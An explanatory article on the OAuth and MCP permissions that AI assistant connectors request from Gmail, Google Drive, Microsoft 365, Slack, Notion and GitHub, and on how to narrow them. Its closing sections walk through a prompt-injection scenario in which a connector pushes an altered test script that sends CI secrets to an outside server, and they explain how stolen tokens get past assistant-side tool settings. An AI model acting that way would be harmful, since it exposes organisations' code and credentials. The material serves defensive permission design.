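# Permissions for third-party connectors to AI assistants: why they include write and delete rights, and how to narrow them

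## How a connector gets access to an account

A connector is a link that lets an AI assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, read from or act in an outside service like a mailbox, file store, calendar, team chat or code platform. OpenAI now calls its connectors apps. The service that holds the data, such as Google, Microsoft, Slack or GitHub, is called the provider. A connector usually works with the authority of one person's account, and it often requests permission to edit, delete and send even when that person only wants it to read. Anthropic warns on its help page that connecting a service gives Claude permission to access and "potentially modify" the data there.

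An employee who wants an assistant to summarise this week's mail from a supplier must first connect the mailbox, which takes a minute and usually happens once. After that, the assistant can search the mailbox whenever a question seems to call for it.

### From the click on Connect to the token

Connectors generally get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to their account in another service without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. The outside program had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also shut out every other program that used it. Under OAuth, the program receives its own credential, which can grant less than full access to the account and can expire.

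The standard defines four roles. The resource owner is the account holder, here the employee. The client is the program that wants access, here the connector. The resource server holds the mail, and the authorization server signs the employee in and issues credentials. In this example, the mail provider runs both servers.

1. The employee clicks Connect. The connector sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, with the connector's identifier, an address to return to, and a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission that covers a fixed set of operations, such as reading mail, or reading, changing and deleting it.
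2. The provider signs the employee in on its own page, so the connector never handles the password. It then shows a consent screen.
3. If the employee agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the connector with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The connector sends the code straight to the authorization server and receives an access token in return, often together with a refresh token. Because of this detour through a code, the tokens themselves never pass through the browser.

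According to Microsoft, the consent screen mainly shows the list of permissions and the publisher's name. The employee wants a summary of one supplier's mail, but the screen describes scopes, and a scope for reading mail covers all the mail in the account. The scopes that the employee approves make up the grant, which can be smaller than the request. Hardt's standard allows the authorization server to ignore some of the requested scopes, based on its own policy or the user's instructions, as long as it tells the client what it granted. Whether a consent screen lets the user reject individual scopes depends on the provider.

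An access token is a string that stands for specific scopes and a specific lifetime. The sample response in Hardt's standard contains a token that lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. A connector that someone consults every few days needs access for longer, so it uses a refresh token. It sends this token only to the authorization server, which issues a new access token with no more scopes than the user originally approved. On Microsoft's consent pages, the permission for lasting access appears as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". A user could easily take that line for boilerplate, and it appears even in sign-in flows that produce no refresh token.

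Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, observes that OAuth captures consent only once, when the user grants access, while the assistant may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined. A valid token shows that the user once approved these scopes, but not that they want a particular message opened today.

### From the question to the provider's answer

The employee now types the question. Most connectors offer their functions to assistants as tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A tool is one action, such as "search messages" or "send message", with a name, a description and a set of parameters. According to MCP's *Tools* (2026) page, the assistant's software fetches the list of tools from the connector's server, the model picks one, the software sends the call with its arguments, and the result goes back to the model. For the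 supplier question, the model would probably call a search tool with the supplier's address and a date range, open the messages it returns, and summarize their text.

The protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", which for permissions is the important difference from older software. In a conventional mail program a person presses Delete, whereas here the person writes a request and the model decides which operations it calls for. Tools can carry annotations about their behaviour, such as a read-only label, but the assistant's software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A read-only label is the tool author's description of the tool and does not reduce the permissions the token grants.

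The assistant usually connects to the connector's server, which in turn connects to the provider, and each connection has its own token. The assistant's first request to the connector's server carries no token. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules, the server rejects that request with a response that identifies the right authorization server and, preferably, lists the scopes the request needs. If the response lists no scopes, the assistant's software should request every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to be minimal. Every later request carries a token. If the token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should identify the missing scope so that the assistant can request it then, a process called step-up authorization.

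The link from the connector's server to the provider is less uniform. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that MCP's authorization rules govern the assistant and the connector's server, and that the server's own access to the provider is separate and often relied on custom code. The Model Context Protocol's current rules, in *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), say that the server must not pass the assistant's token on to the provider's interface. It needs another token, which the provider's authorization server issues. Where the provider runs the connector's server itself, as in Dissanayaka's example of a company file store, a single link may be enough.

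Each of the two tokens has its own scopes, so anyone reviewing a connector has two sets to check. Even if the scopes between the assistant and the connector's server are narrow, those on the provider's token, which gives that server access to the mailbox, may still be broad. Below, "scopes" means the scopes on the provider's token unless stated otherwise.

When the search call reaches the mail provider, the provider must check that the token is valid, that it has not expired, and that its scopes cover the request. If the connector is acting for a user, the provider also checks what that user is allowed to do. The messages then go back through the same chain to the model.

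### What "on your behalf" means

Consent screens and help pages often say that a connector acts "on your behalf". This usually means that it holds a delegated permission, which lets it act as a signed-in user but never do more than that user may do. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of Alice, who wants to open a file through an outside app. If the app has a scope for reading files and the file is in Alice's own drive, the request succeeds. If the file is in a colleague's drive that Alice has no right to read, the request fails, even though the app has the scope. It also fails if Alice has never granted the scope, even for her own file.

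The alternative is an application permission, which a program holds in its own name, often across a whole organisation. It suits backups and other jobs that run with nobody signed in. The two types can share a name, which makes them easy to confuse in a permission request. Microsoft's comparison comes to this:

| | Delegated permission | Application permission |
|---|---|---|
| Whose authority the program uses | The signed-in user's | Its own |
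| Who can approve it | The user for their own data, or an administrator for everyone | In general, only an administrator |
| When the program can request it | In advance or at sign-in | In advance only |
| What `Files.Read.All` reaches | Files that the user can open | Every file in the organisation |

Microsoft also requires an administrator to approve some powerful delegated permissions. What a connector can do with a delegated permission depends on the account of the person who approves it. If an ordinary employee approves a broad scope, the connector can damage that employee's own mail and whatever colleagues have shared, but it may reach much more if a system administrator approves the same scope.

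Anthropic describes its connectors as using delegated access, so if a person cannot open a file or channel at the provider, the connector cannot reach it from Claude either. The one exception it names is a custom connector that uses a shared credential, which can reach whatever that credential can reach, regardless of who is using it. An employee could then use the assistant to read records that the provider would not let them open directly.

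South notes that when an assistant acts on a user's behalf, providers often log its call in the same form as an action by the user. An investigator who finds a deleted folder may therefore be unable to tell from the log whether the user or the assistant deleted it. South proposes a token that identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that used it.

### Four limits on what can happen

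Four separate limits control which operations the employee's question can trigger on the mailbox. They are easy to confuse because all four are called "permissions".

Four controls limit what a connector can do. The provider enforces user rights, meaning what the employee's account may do at the provider, and the scopes in the grant. The assistant enforces the other two, which are the tools that the user or organisation has switched on and the rule for when it must ask before using a tool. In Claude, for example, an organisation's owner can set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".

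Let U be the set of operations that the user may perform at the provider, S the set that the scopes allow, and T the set that the active tools can perform. The authority reachable through the assistant is the intersection of the three:

R = U ∩ S ∩ T

A connector can perform an operation only if the user's rights (U), the application's permissions (S) and the assistant's tool settings (T) all allow it. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls the overlap between the first two, U ∩ S, the "effective permission". The tool settings can narrow that overlap but never widen it. An application permission involves no signed-in user, so the connector's resulting access (R) is S ∩ T. With a shared credential, U is the rights of the account behind the credential, not the employee's own.

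Approval does not appear in the formula because it removes nothing from R. If "send message" is set to "Needs approval", the assistant can still send mail once the employee clicks yes. Blocking the tool, by contrast, removes the operation from T. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require this, so the user's software may not offer that option.

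The distinction between the provider's limits and the assistant's matters most when somebody steals a token. An ordinary access token is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the companion standard on such tokens, state that any party in possession of one can use it. A thief who takes the provider's token from the connector's server can call the provider directly, without the assistant. The provider still checks user rights and scopes. It has no knowledge of which tools the employee had switched off or which ones needed approval. The thief's reach is therefore

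U ∩ S

and the Model Context Protocol warns that requests with stolen tokens look legitimate to the server that receives them. A thief who instead takes the token for the connector's server is somewhat worse off, since that server will perform only the operations it has been built to perform. But the switches in the assistant do not bind this thief either.

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen access token works. A refresh token lasts longer, but the authorization server ties it to one client, and if that client has its own credentials, the thief needs those too. *OAuth DPoP* (Fett, 2023) describes an exception to the bearer rule in which the authorization server binds the access token to a public key, and the client must prove that it holds the matching private key each time it uses the token. A copied token is then useless on its own. None of these measures changes U or S, so the scopes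 still determine how much a thief who gets past them can reach.

### An invented example with numbers

In this invented example, a mail provider offers 30 operations. An employee's account may perform 24 of them; the other six concern administration or shared mailboxes to which the employee has no rights. The connector requests one broad mail scope, which covers 18 operations. Two of those act on the shared mailboxes, which leaves 16 that both the scope and the employee's account allow. Of these 16, six read, seven create or change something, one sends and two delete.

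The connector offers nine tools, and each performs one operation within the scope. The employer has switched off four: send, label, archive and move to trash. The other five search messages, open a message, open a thread, save a draft and search a shared mailbox. The provider refuses the shared-mailbox search for this employee. That leaves four operations, and the assistant must ask before it saves a draft.

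| Who is acting | Limits that apply | Operations available |
|---|---|---|
| The employee, directly at the provider | User rights | 24 |
| A thief with the provider's token | User rights and scopes | 16 |
| The assistant | User rights, scopes and active tools | 4, one of them only after approval |

The supplier summary needs only two operations, searching messages and opening them. Excess permissions are operations that the grant allows but that the connector's tools, or the current task, do not need. The grant here allows 16 operations, of which eight are excess for the connector's nine tools and 14 are excess for the summary alone.

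The employer switched off four tools, which cut the number of operations the assistant could perform from eight to four. The thief could still perform 16. A read-only scope would limit the thief to six operations and the assistant to three, but the draft tool would stop working.

Counts like these are a crude measure because permanent deletion and opening a message each count as one operation. They also don't show how much data an operation can reach. A search tool that can find one supplier's mail can also search the rest of the mailbox.

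## What connectors to email, files and calendars ask for

The provider writes the plain-language line for each scope on a consent screen, so the wording is the same whether OpenAI or a two-person startup requests the scope. Each line needs checking for what actions it would allow the connector to take, and on how much of the user's data.

### Google Drive

Google offers about ten Drive scopes, and four matter most here. The consent wording below comes from Google's list for developers, except the `drive.readonly` line, which comes from an older version Google published.

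| Scope | Consent line | Files it reaches | Can it change or delete them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `drive.metadata.readonly` | "See information about your Google Drive files" | All, without their contents | No |
| `drive.readonly` | "See and download all your Google Drive files" | All | No |
| `drive.file` | "See, edit, create, and delete only the specific Google Drive files" used with the app | Those used with the app | Yes |
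| `drive` | "See, edit, create, and delete all of your Google Drive files" | All | Yes |

The metadata scope lets the connector see titles, dates and folders. A title alone can reveal a lot, as with a file called "Redundancies, March". `drive.readonly` lets the connector download everything the user can open, which is enough for searching and summarizing.

The `drive.file` scope covers far fewer files than `drive.readonly` but lets a connector do more to them. Google describes it as file-by-file access to files that the app created or that the user opened with it, until the user deauthorizes the app. Because its consent line contains the words "create, and delete", a user who scans the screen for "delete" could easily reject `drive.file` and approve `drive.readonly`, which lets a connector copy out the whole Drive.

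ShareWatch, a service that lets Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants work on Google documents, requests only the `drive.file` scope for file contents. Its marketplace listing, updated on 17 October 2026, shows the full permission line, including "create, and delete". Users choose the files through Google's file picker or Drive's "Open with" menu. ShareWatch turns deletion off by default, though its token would still permit deleting those files. An assistant with no other Drive scope cannot search for a contract that nobody has picked.

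The consent line for the full `drive` scope mentions editing and deletion but not sharing, which the scope also allows. OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, a Chinese edition of its guide to Google data in ChatGPT, lists sharing among the file actions that need `drive`. A connector that shares a file with an outsider may do more harm than one that deletes it.

Google also has no Drive scope that lets a program move files to the trash but not delete them permanently. Its developer interface includes a delete command that skips the trash, and the `drive` scope allows that command on files the user owns. So a connector with this scope whose only deletion tool is "move to trash" still holds a token that can permanently delete those files.

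### Gmail

Gmail's main scopes differ mostly in the operations they allow. The table follows Google's scope descriptions, except for the entries on drafts, which come from the rules for Gmail's individual commands.

| Scope | Read mail | Write drafts | Send | Move to trash | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | No | Drafts only |
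| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| Full mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every scope in the table that lets a program write a draft also lets it send one. Google describes `gmail.compose` as "Manage drafts and send emails". Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, which documents the tools of Google's own Gmail server for assistants, specifies that the tool for creating a draft needs `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` or the full-mailbox scope, all of which allow sending. A Gmail connector that "only drafts" therefore has no tool for sending email, but its token still allows it.

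The *Gmail API Scopes Reference* from EmailEngine, an email software vendor, describes a combination of scopes that lets a program read and send mail and manage labels, but not move or trash messages. The sending scope in that combination, `gmail.send`, does not let the program save a draft for a person to check first.

The `gmail.modify` scope needs the most careful reading. Google describes it as permission to "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account", and adds that it does not allow immediate, permanent deletion of messages and threads. But a connector with this scope can still move messages to the trash, and Gmail deletes them after 30 days, so a message trashed at the start of someone's long leave may be gone when they return. The connector can also send emails, which nobody can recall once they have arrived.

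Google tells developers to request full mailbox access only if their program must delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash, because narrower scopes cover everything else. A developer whose connector requests full access should be able to name the feature that needs it.

A separate scope, `gmail.settings.basic`, covers filters and other settings. It merits extra scrutiny because a filter keeps working after the user disconnects the program that created it. For example, a filter that sends a supplier's mail to the trash would keep doing so until someone noticed.

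### Microsoft 365, Slack and Notion

Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365, separates drafting from sending. `Mail.Read` lets a connector read mail. `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets it create, change and delete messages, including drafts, but sending needs `Mail.Send`. If an administrator approves only the first two, Microsoft will refuse any attempt to send, whereas Gmail has no scope that allows drafting but not sending. But a connector that saves drafts through `Mail.ReadWrite` can also delete other mail, while one that uses Google's `gmail.compose` can delete only drafts.

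`Files.Read` and `Files.ReadWrite` cover the signed-in user's own files. Adding `.All` to either one extends it to every file the user can open, including files shared by colleagues. Here too, "ReadWrite" includes the right to delete, although "delete" is not in the name.

Slack has many small scopes, each named after an object and an action. Scalekit's *Gmail Scopes*, a vendor's guide that also covers Slack, gives `channels:read` for reading channels and `chat:write` for sending messages. Despite its name, `channels:read` only lists public channels and their details, and reading the messages in them takes `channels:history`. Private channels and direct messages have their own scopes. If the token acts as the user, `chat:write` also allows editing and deleting messages that the user could edit or delete in Slack. Because Slack's scopes are small, a request is often long, but a long list of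 them can allow less than a single Google scope.

Notion has a much shorter list of permissions. A developer who builds on its public interface sets a few capabilities, chiefly reading, inserting and updating content. The user then picks the pages that the integration may reach, which also gives it their subpages. As with `drive.file`, access depends largely on what the user selects. Moving a page to the trash counts as an update, so an integration can request permission to do it without mentioning deletion.

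### Four requests compared

The following table shows four requests for Google data. OpenAI lists the scopes for ChatGPT's Google apps, and xAI's *Google Drive* lists those for the company's assistant, Grok. Google publishes the scopes for its Workspace MCP servers, which a customer can connect to Claude or another assistant. The last row comes from *When users connect to Google Drive, there should be more control*, issue AI-1189 in Atlassian's public tracker, and covers the Drive connection for Rovo, Atlassian's AI search and chat product.

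| Request | Date | Mail | Files | Calendar | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Google apps | List announced for 15 June 2026 | `gmail.modify` | `drive`, three read-only Drive scopes, and read and write scopes for Docs, Sheets and Slides | `calendar.events` | Contacts and Meet records (read-only), BigQuery databases (read and write) |
| Grok's Drive connector | 5 May 2026 | None | `drive.metadata.readonly`, `drive.readonly`, `drive` (marked optional) | None | Email address of the account |
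| Google's Workspace MCP servers | Undated | `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose` | `drive.readonly`, `drive.file`, plus write scopes if the customer adds Docs, Sheets or Slides | Three read-only scopes | Contacts and staff directory (read-only), Chat, Classroom |
| Atlassian's Drive connection | December 2025 or earlier | None | `drive`, `drive.readonly`, `drive.file` | Edit events; edit, share and delete whole calendars | Two sets of contacts, staff directory (read-only) |

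Three of the four lists contain `drive` alongside narrower scopes that it already covers. The quickest way to read such a list is to find the broadest line for each kind of data and cross out the lines it covers. This reduces Atlassian's eight consent lines to five: all Drive files, all calendars, saved contacts, automatically saved "other contacts" and the company directory.

The narrower scopes still matter if the connector can request them on their own. OpenAI states that ChatGPT requests the Google scopes needed for the actions a workspace has enabled. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* separates reading files and viewing metadata from creating and updating files, and these can need different permissions. An organisation that disables every Drive action that changes a file should therefore be able to do without the `drive` scope. Judging by OpenAI's list, where `gmail.modify`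 is the only Gmail scope, an organisation that wants ChatGPT only to search mail would still have to approve a scope that covers sending and trashing.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) found the same Gmail and Calendar scopes in OpenAI's documentation on 30 August. Two days earlier, OpenAI had begun letting users connect several Google accounts at once. Someone who connects a work account and a personal one approves that access twice, and ChatGPT can then use both mailboxes in the same conversation.

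Grok's list shows how a vendor's description of a permission can differ from the provider's. xAI says the `drive` scope is for creating and modifying files, but Google's description of the same scope includes deletion, and xAI's own list of capabilities includes trashing files. xAI marks the scope as optional, but its instructions only tell the user to review the permissions and click Allow, so it is unclear how a user would decline just that scope. Google does have a consent screen that lets people choose permissions individually. Google (2026) extended it on 20 January to all Google Chat apps built with Apps Script, its scripting tool, but that is little evidence of what a Drive connector's users will see.

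Google's own servers request the narrowest mail and basic file access of the four. With the scopes in the table, an assistant can read the whole Drive but can change only files used with the app, and it cannot trash mail. It could still send mail, for the reason given above, although in Google's example it saves a draft for the user to review and send. Google's description of the product includes scheduling meetings, but all three calendar scopes are read-only, so scheduling would need another scope.

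Google's servers for Docs, Sheets and Slides broaden the narrow file access. Each adds a write scope that covers all the user's files of its type. A customer who adds all three has given the assistant write access to most of what an office keeps in Drive, even though the line for `drive.file` still mentions access to specific files only.

In issue AI-1189, an Atlassian employee describes the eight permissions as "often too invasive" and reports that Google Workspace administrators often block them. The goal in the issue is to let people view Drive results in Rovo, which makes the two calendar permissions hard to explain. One is "View and edit events on all your calendars", and the other begins "See, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars". The first doesn't mention deletion, but the matching scope, `calendar.events`, also allows deleting events. ChatGPT requests that scope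 too.

At the time, Atlassian's users had to accept all eight permissions or go without the connection. The issue lists specific permissions, but it had no votes and two watchers, so it is poor evidence of how many customers objected. It may also be out of date. Atlassian's *Connect Google Drive to Teamwork Graph* describes a newer arrangement in which an administrator sets up a sync that indexes files for search, while Rovo uses each person's own Google access to fetch data during a conversation. These grants are separate, and according to an answer on Atlassian Community, the administrator's allowlist controls only what the sync indexes and does not stop Rovo from reading other files through a user's own grant. The answer recommends blocking the scope on Google's side instead.

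### How the requests grew during 2026

At the start of the year, several of these connectors mainly searched and summarized. OpenAI was due to add new actions for Drive files, BigQuery and Google Meet on 15 June, and warned administrators that these would need additional scopes. If a workspace enabled new actions by default, its users could have them from that date unless an administrator turned them off. Existing connections would remain, but users might have to reconnect before a new action would work.

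On 7 July Anthropic added write tools to its Microsoft 365 connector, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The tools let Claude draft, send and organise email, manage calendar events, change mailbox settings, and create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Access to Teams stayed read-only. Members could use the new tools only after a Microsoft administrator consented to a larger set of permissions and an administrator enabled the tools in Claude. Organisations that took no action kept the connector as they had already approved it.

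Claude's Gmail and Drive connectors followed in mid-August. The release notes don't list this change, so the date comes from press reports. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, had reported the sending feature by 18 August. On 19 August, Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement on X and said that Claude could previously check and summarize mail but not reply to it. The Drive connector gained file management at the same time, including sharing, moving and deleting. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes deletion as moving files to the trash, and states that Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, shares, moves or trashes, except in Auto mode.

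A connector that already holds `gmail.compose` for drafting could add a send tool without showing users a new consent screen, because they approved sending along with drafts. Microsoft has a separate permission for sending, `Mail.Send`, so a connector that holds only `Mail.ReadWrite` would need new consent before it could send mail.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 16 October that it had retired ChatGPT's administrator-managed sync connectors, and directed customers to its real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams. According to OpenAI, the older Drive sync used a service account (an account that belongs to a program), which a Google administrator created with read-only access to the organisation's Drive. The real-time app reaches only the files that each user can open, so each connection covers less data, but it can also change files unless an administrator disables those actions.

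Anthropic's documentation on Claude is inconsistent about these changes. In one undated guide, Anthropic still describes the Gmail connector as read-only and says Claude cannot create, send or modify emails. In another, it says the Drive connector, which Google builds and runs, can search, read and create files. The tool lists in Anthropic's connector directory are better evidence of what the connectors can do, and they match the August reports. The *Gmail* entry lists tools for sending, replying to, forwarding and trashing emails, and for creating filters. The *Google Drive* entry includes `share_file` and `trash_file`.

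Claude has no row in the table because Anthropic's guides and directory list what Claude can do but not the Google scopes. The tools still show the minimum access needed, since trashing a message requires at least `gmail.modify` and creating a filter requires `gmail.settings.basic`. A reviewer who relied on the read-only description would expect only `gmail.readonly`.

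## What connectors to code platforms ask for

GitHub stores each project's files and their change history in a repository. Developers normally propose changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before someone merges them into the main version. Issues hold bug reports and tasks. An assistant that explains code or summarizes pull requests only needs to read this material, but some connectors can't request read-only access. The access a connector can request depends on whether it connects to GitHub as an OAuth app, as a GitHub App or with a personal access token.

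### OAuth apps and the `repo` scope

An OAuth app works like most of the mail and file connectors above. To reach private code it needs the `repo` scope, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines as full access to public and private repositories. That includes reading and writing code, managing collaborators and setting up webhooks, which send automatic messages to another server when something happens in a repository. The scope also covers some things that belong to the organisation, such as its projects and team memberships.

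To read private code on GitHub, an OAuth app needs the `repo` scope, which also lets it change that code. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* states, "Currently, you can't scope source code access to read-only." Reading issues or pull requests in a private repository also requires `repo`, while reading public repositories requires no scope. GitHub tells developers that users can edit the scopes they grant, but removing `repo` also stops the app from reading private code.

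Elsewhere GitHub does separate the two. `read:project` lets an app read project boards, for instance, and `project` lets it change them. A few powerful rights also need a scope of their own:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `delete_repo` | Deleting repositories that the user administers |
| `workflow` | Adding and changing the files that define automated builds |
| `admin:org` | Managing the organisation, its teams and its members |
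| `delete:packages` | Deleting published software packages |

A connector with only the `repo` scope cannot delete a repository, but it can delete all the files in one. The history normally preserves the old versions, though write access also lets the connector rewrite the history of an unprotected branch (a branch is a parallel version of the code). An app normally needs the `workflow` scope to commit a build file, but it can do so without that scope if an identical file exists at the same path on another branch.

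### GitHub Apps and fine-grained tokens

A GitHub App requests separate permissions for areas such as code (which GitHub calls "Contents"), issues, pull requests and builds, and most of these permissions have a read-only version. In GitHub's example, an OAuth app that needs to read a repository's contents must request `repo`, which also lets it edit the contents and settings, whereas a GitHub App can request read access alone. A GitHub App can also request access to pull requests without access to the rest of the code. According to GitHub, the tokens a GitHub App uses to act as itself expire after an hour, while an OAuth app's token stays active until someone revokes it.

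The developer of a GitHub App sets its permissions, and whoever installs the app chooses which repositories it can access. If the developer adds a permission later, an owner has to approve it. Until then, the installation keeps its old permissions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code with GitHub Enterprise Server*, a guide to using Claude's coding agent with a self-hosted copy of GitHub.

A GitHub App can act for a signed-in user or as itself, much like Microsoft's delegated and application permissions. For each job, a developer can request a token that is narrower than the app's full access. Posit, which makes software for publishing data applications, lets administrators restrict such a token to named repositories and to permissions such as `contents:read`. If they leave those fields empty, the token gets all of the app's access.

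A fine-grained personal access token is a string that a user creates in GitHub's settings and pastes into the connector's configuration. The user picks one account or organisation, the repositories, the permissions and an expiry date. GitHub recommends these tokens over the older "classic" ones, which use the same broad scopes as OAuth apps. For long-lived integrations, it suggests a GitHub App instead.

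### Two repositories out of 40

At a hypothetical company with 40 private repositories, a reviewer can read all of them and change 30. The reviewer wants an assistant to read pull requests in two of those 30.

| Route | Repositories it can read | What it can read there | Repositories it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth app with `repo` | 40 | Code, issues, pull requests | 30 |
| GitHub App with read-only access to pull requests | 2 | Pull requests, basic metadata | 0 |
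| GitHub App with write access to code, issues and pull requests | 2 | Code, issues, pull requests | 2 |
| Fine-grained token with read-only access to pull requests | 2 | Pull requests, basic metadata | 0 |

The OAuth app could access 38 repositories unrelated to the task and change 28 of them. It could also access the reviewer's personal repositories and those of any other organisation the reviewer belongs to, unless that organisation restricts such apps.

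The read-only GitHub App and the fine-grained token give access to the same data, but the reviewer can create the token alone, unless the company requires approval, while someone with administrative rights has to install the app. An assistant vendor's ready-made app is more likely to have the permissions in the third row, because the vendor has already chosen them. If the assistant has to see the code around a change, the read-only app or token also needs read access to Contents.

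### What Claude and ChatGPT request

In an ordinary chat, Claude's GitHub integration reads only file names and contents. Anthropic states that it doesn't read commit history, pull requests or issues, so it could not do the reviewer's job. To give Claude access to a private repository, the user installs the Claude GitHub App on all repositories or on selected ones.

According to Anthropic's guide to running Claude Code inside GitHub's build system, the Claude GitHub App needs read and write access to contents, issues and pull requests. That access allows much more than the chat integration can do. If the guide to the chat integration refers to the same app, as the name suggests, someone who connects a repository just to ask questions about it also grants permission to change its code.

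The Claude GitHub App may have more permissions than these, because it is also used by Claude Tag, a beta product that lets teams give Claude tasks in Slack. Anthropic says that Claude can re-run and cancel builds through Claude Tag, delete their logs and propose changes to build files. The three permissions above don't cover all of this, since editing build files requires GitHub's separate "Workflows" permission. The list that GitHub shows at installation is therefore better evidence of the app's permissions than either guide. In a Slack channel, Claude acts under the app's own identity in the repositories assigned to that channel, so a member could ask about code that their own GitHub account cannot open.

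For self-hosted GitHub, where the customer creates the app, Anthropic lists nine permissions and gives a reason for each. Write access to contents is for pushing branches, and write access to checks is for posting code review results. Write access to webhooks is only for automatically syncing plugin marketplaces, so a customer that doesn't use that feature doesn't appear to need that permission.

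According to OpenAI's *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's GitHub app can only read repositories, and the user chooses which ones in GitHub. Users who want to change code must use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The permissions granted in GitHub may be broader than what these tools can do. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Agent unable to write to GitHub (e.g., make a PR) through Codex*, a user reports that GitHub listed read and write access to code, issues, pull requests, builds and workflow files for the "ChatGPT Codex Connector", but the agent said it couldn't open a pull request. This is one person's report from the time of GPT-5, so the permissions may have changed.

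Organisations with their own GitHub Enterprise host can create the GitHub App themselves and choose its permissions, as OpenAI's *Set up the GitHub Enterprise app template in ChatGPT* describes. For searching and answering questions, the guide suggests read-only access to metadata and contents, plus issues, pull requests and builds if needed. The reviewer in the example could start with metadata and pull requests.

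### GitHub's own MCP server

GitHub runs a server that offers its functions to any assistant that supports MCP, and publishes a version that customers can run themselves. GitHub (2026) lists 20 groups of tools in the June release. Five are on by default, including those for repositories, issues and pull requests, so an assistant connected with the default settings gets tools for deleting files and merging pull requests.

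GitHub also lists the OAuth scope each tool needs. The tool that reads a pull request and the tool that merges it both need `repo`. GitHub's advice on "minimum scopes" for tokens starts with `repo` too.

This weakens step-up authorization, which GitHub (2026) announced for its hosted server in January. The assistant needs the `repo` scope the first time it reads a private pull request, and can then merge one without further consent. The software that connects to the server can use a GitHub App instead of an OAuth app, and then the GitHub App's permissions apply.

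Customers can limit the tools by switching on only some groups. They can also name individual tools, alone or in combination with groups (GitHub, 2025). Read-only mode removes every tool that writes, even one the customer has requested by name. On the hosted server, customers can turn it on with the `X-MCP-Readonly` header or an address ending in `/readonly`, according to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*.

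None of these settings narrows the token, so someone who steals a `repo` token from a read-only setup can still push code. With a fine-grained token, the server still shows all its tools, but GitHub rejects any calls the token doesn't permit. The reviewer would do best with both a fine-grained token for the two repositories and read-only mode, which keeps unusable tools out of the assistant's list.

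The server also has a "lockdown mode", which withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories if their authors lack the right to push code there. It guards against prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text it has read as an instruction. Anyone can open an issue in most public repositories, and an assistant that reads the issue may also have access to private repositories.

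### GitLab and issue trackers

GitLab, GitHub's main competitor, does offer read-only scopes for private code. `read_repository` allows reading the code, and `read_api` covers nearly everything else a user can read, including merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. The `api` scope adds full write access. With `read_api`, the reviewer's connector could read all 40 projects but not change them. A GitLab project access token limits access to a single project.

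Issue trackers hold less dangerous material, and their scopes are simpler. Linear has `read` and `write`, plus narrower scopes such as `comments:create` for a connector that only needs to add comments. Jira separates `read:jira-work` from `write:jira-work`, but the write scope also allows deleting issues.

An integration between an issue tracker and a code platform has its own permissions. Atlassian requests read and write access to issues and pull requests for its GitHub app, partly so that the app can turn Jira issue numbers in comments into links. A company that gives its assistant read-only access to Jira may already have granted this write access to Atlassian's app.

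### Why write access to code reaches further

A change that a connector makes to code can run within seconds, whereas a change to a document usually does no harm until somebody reads or relies on it. Many repositories contain workflow files, which tell GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, to run commands when someone pushes a change or opens a pull request. These commands can test or deploy code, and Actions also stores secrets such as deployment keys.

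In Anthropic's sample workflows, one run can hold an Anthropic API key, and another can hold a GitHub App's private key and a login to Amazon's cloud. A connector with write access could push a branch on which it has altered a test script, perhaps because of prompt injection.

1. The push starts the repository's usual test workflow.
2. A build machine downloads the branch and runs the altered script.
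3. The script reads any secrets that the workflow passes to that step and sends them to an outside server.
4. Whoever runs that server can now use the cloud account directly, without going through GitHub.

The connector doesn't need the `workflow` scope for this because it changed the script, not the workflow file. With that scope, it could write a workflow that uses any secret stored for the repository. The formula R = U ∩ S ∩ T understates what a code connector can reach, because the build runs with credentials the connector was never granted. In its own system of AI agents in Actions, GitHub makes permissions read-only by default and handles writes in a separate job.

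Branch protection is the usual defence. An administrator can require that changes to a chosen branch go through a pull request with approving reviews and passing tests. If the company deploys only from a protected main branch, a connector cannot normally put code into production on its own. But this would not have stopped the build in the example above, which ran on another branch before any review. Branch protection also doesn't stop a connector from reading code or editing issues.

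The value of a required review also depends on whose identity the connector uses. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if a connector acts as the user, a colleague has to approve its pull requests. If it acts as a GitHub App, the app is the author, and Anthropic points out that the person who asked Claude for a change can then approve and merge it alone. Anthropic suggests requiring either two approvals or a custom check that only Claude's pull requests must pass, and cancelling earlier approvals when new commits arrive. But a connector that acts as the user could approve a colleague's change in the user's name if it has a tool for submitting reviews.

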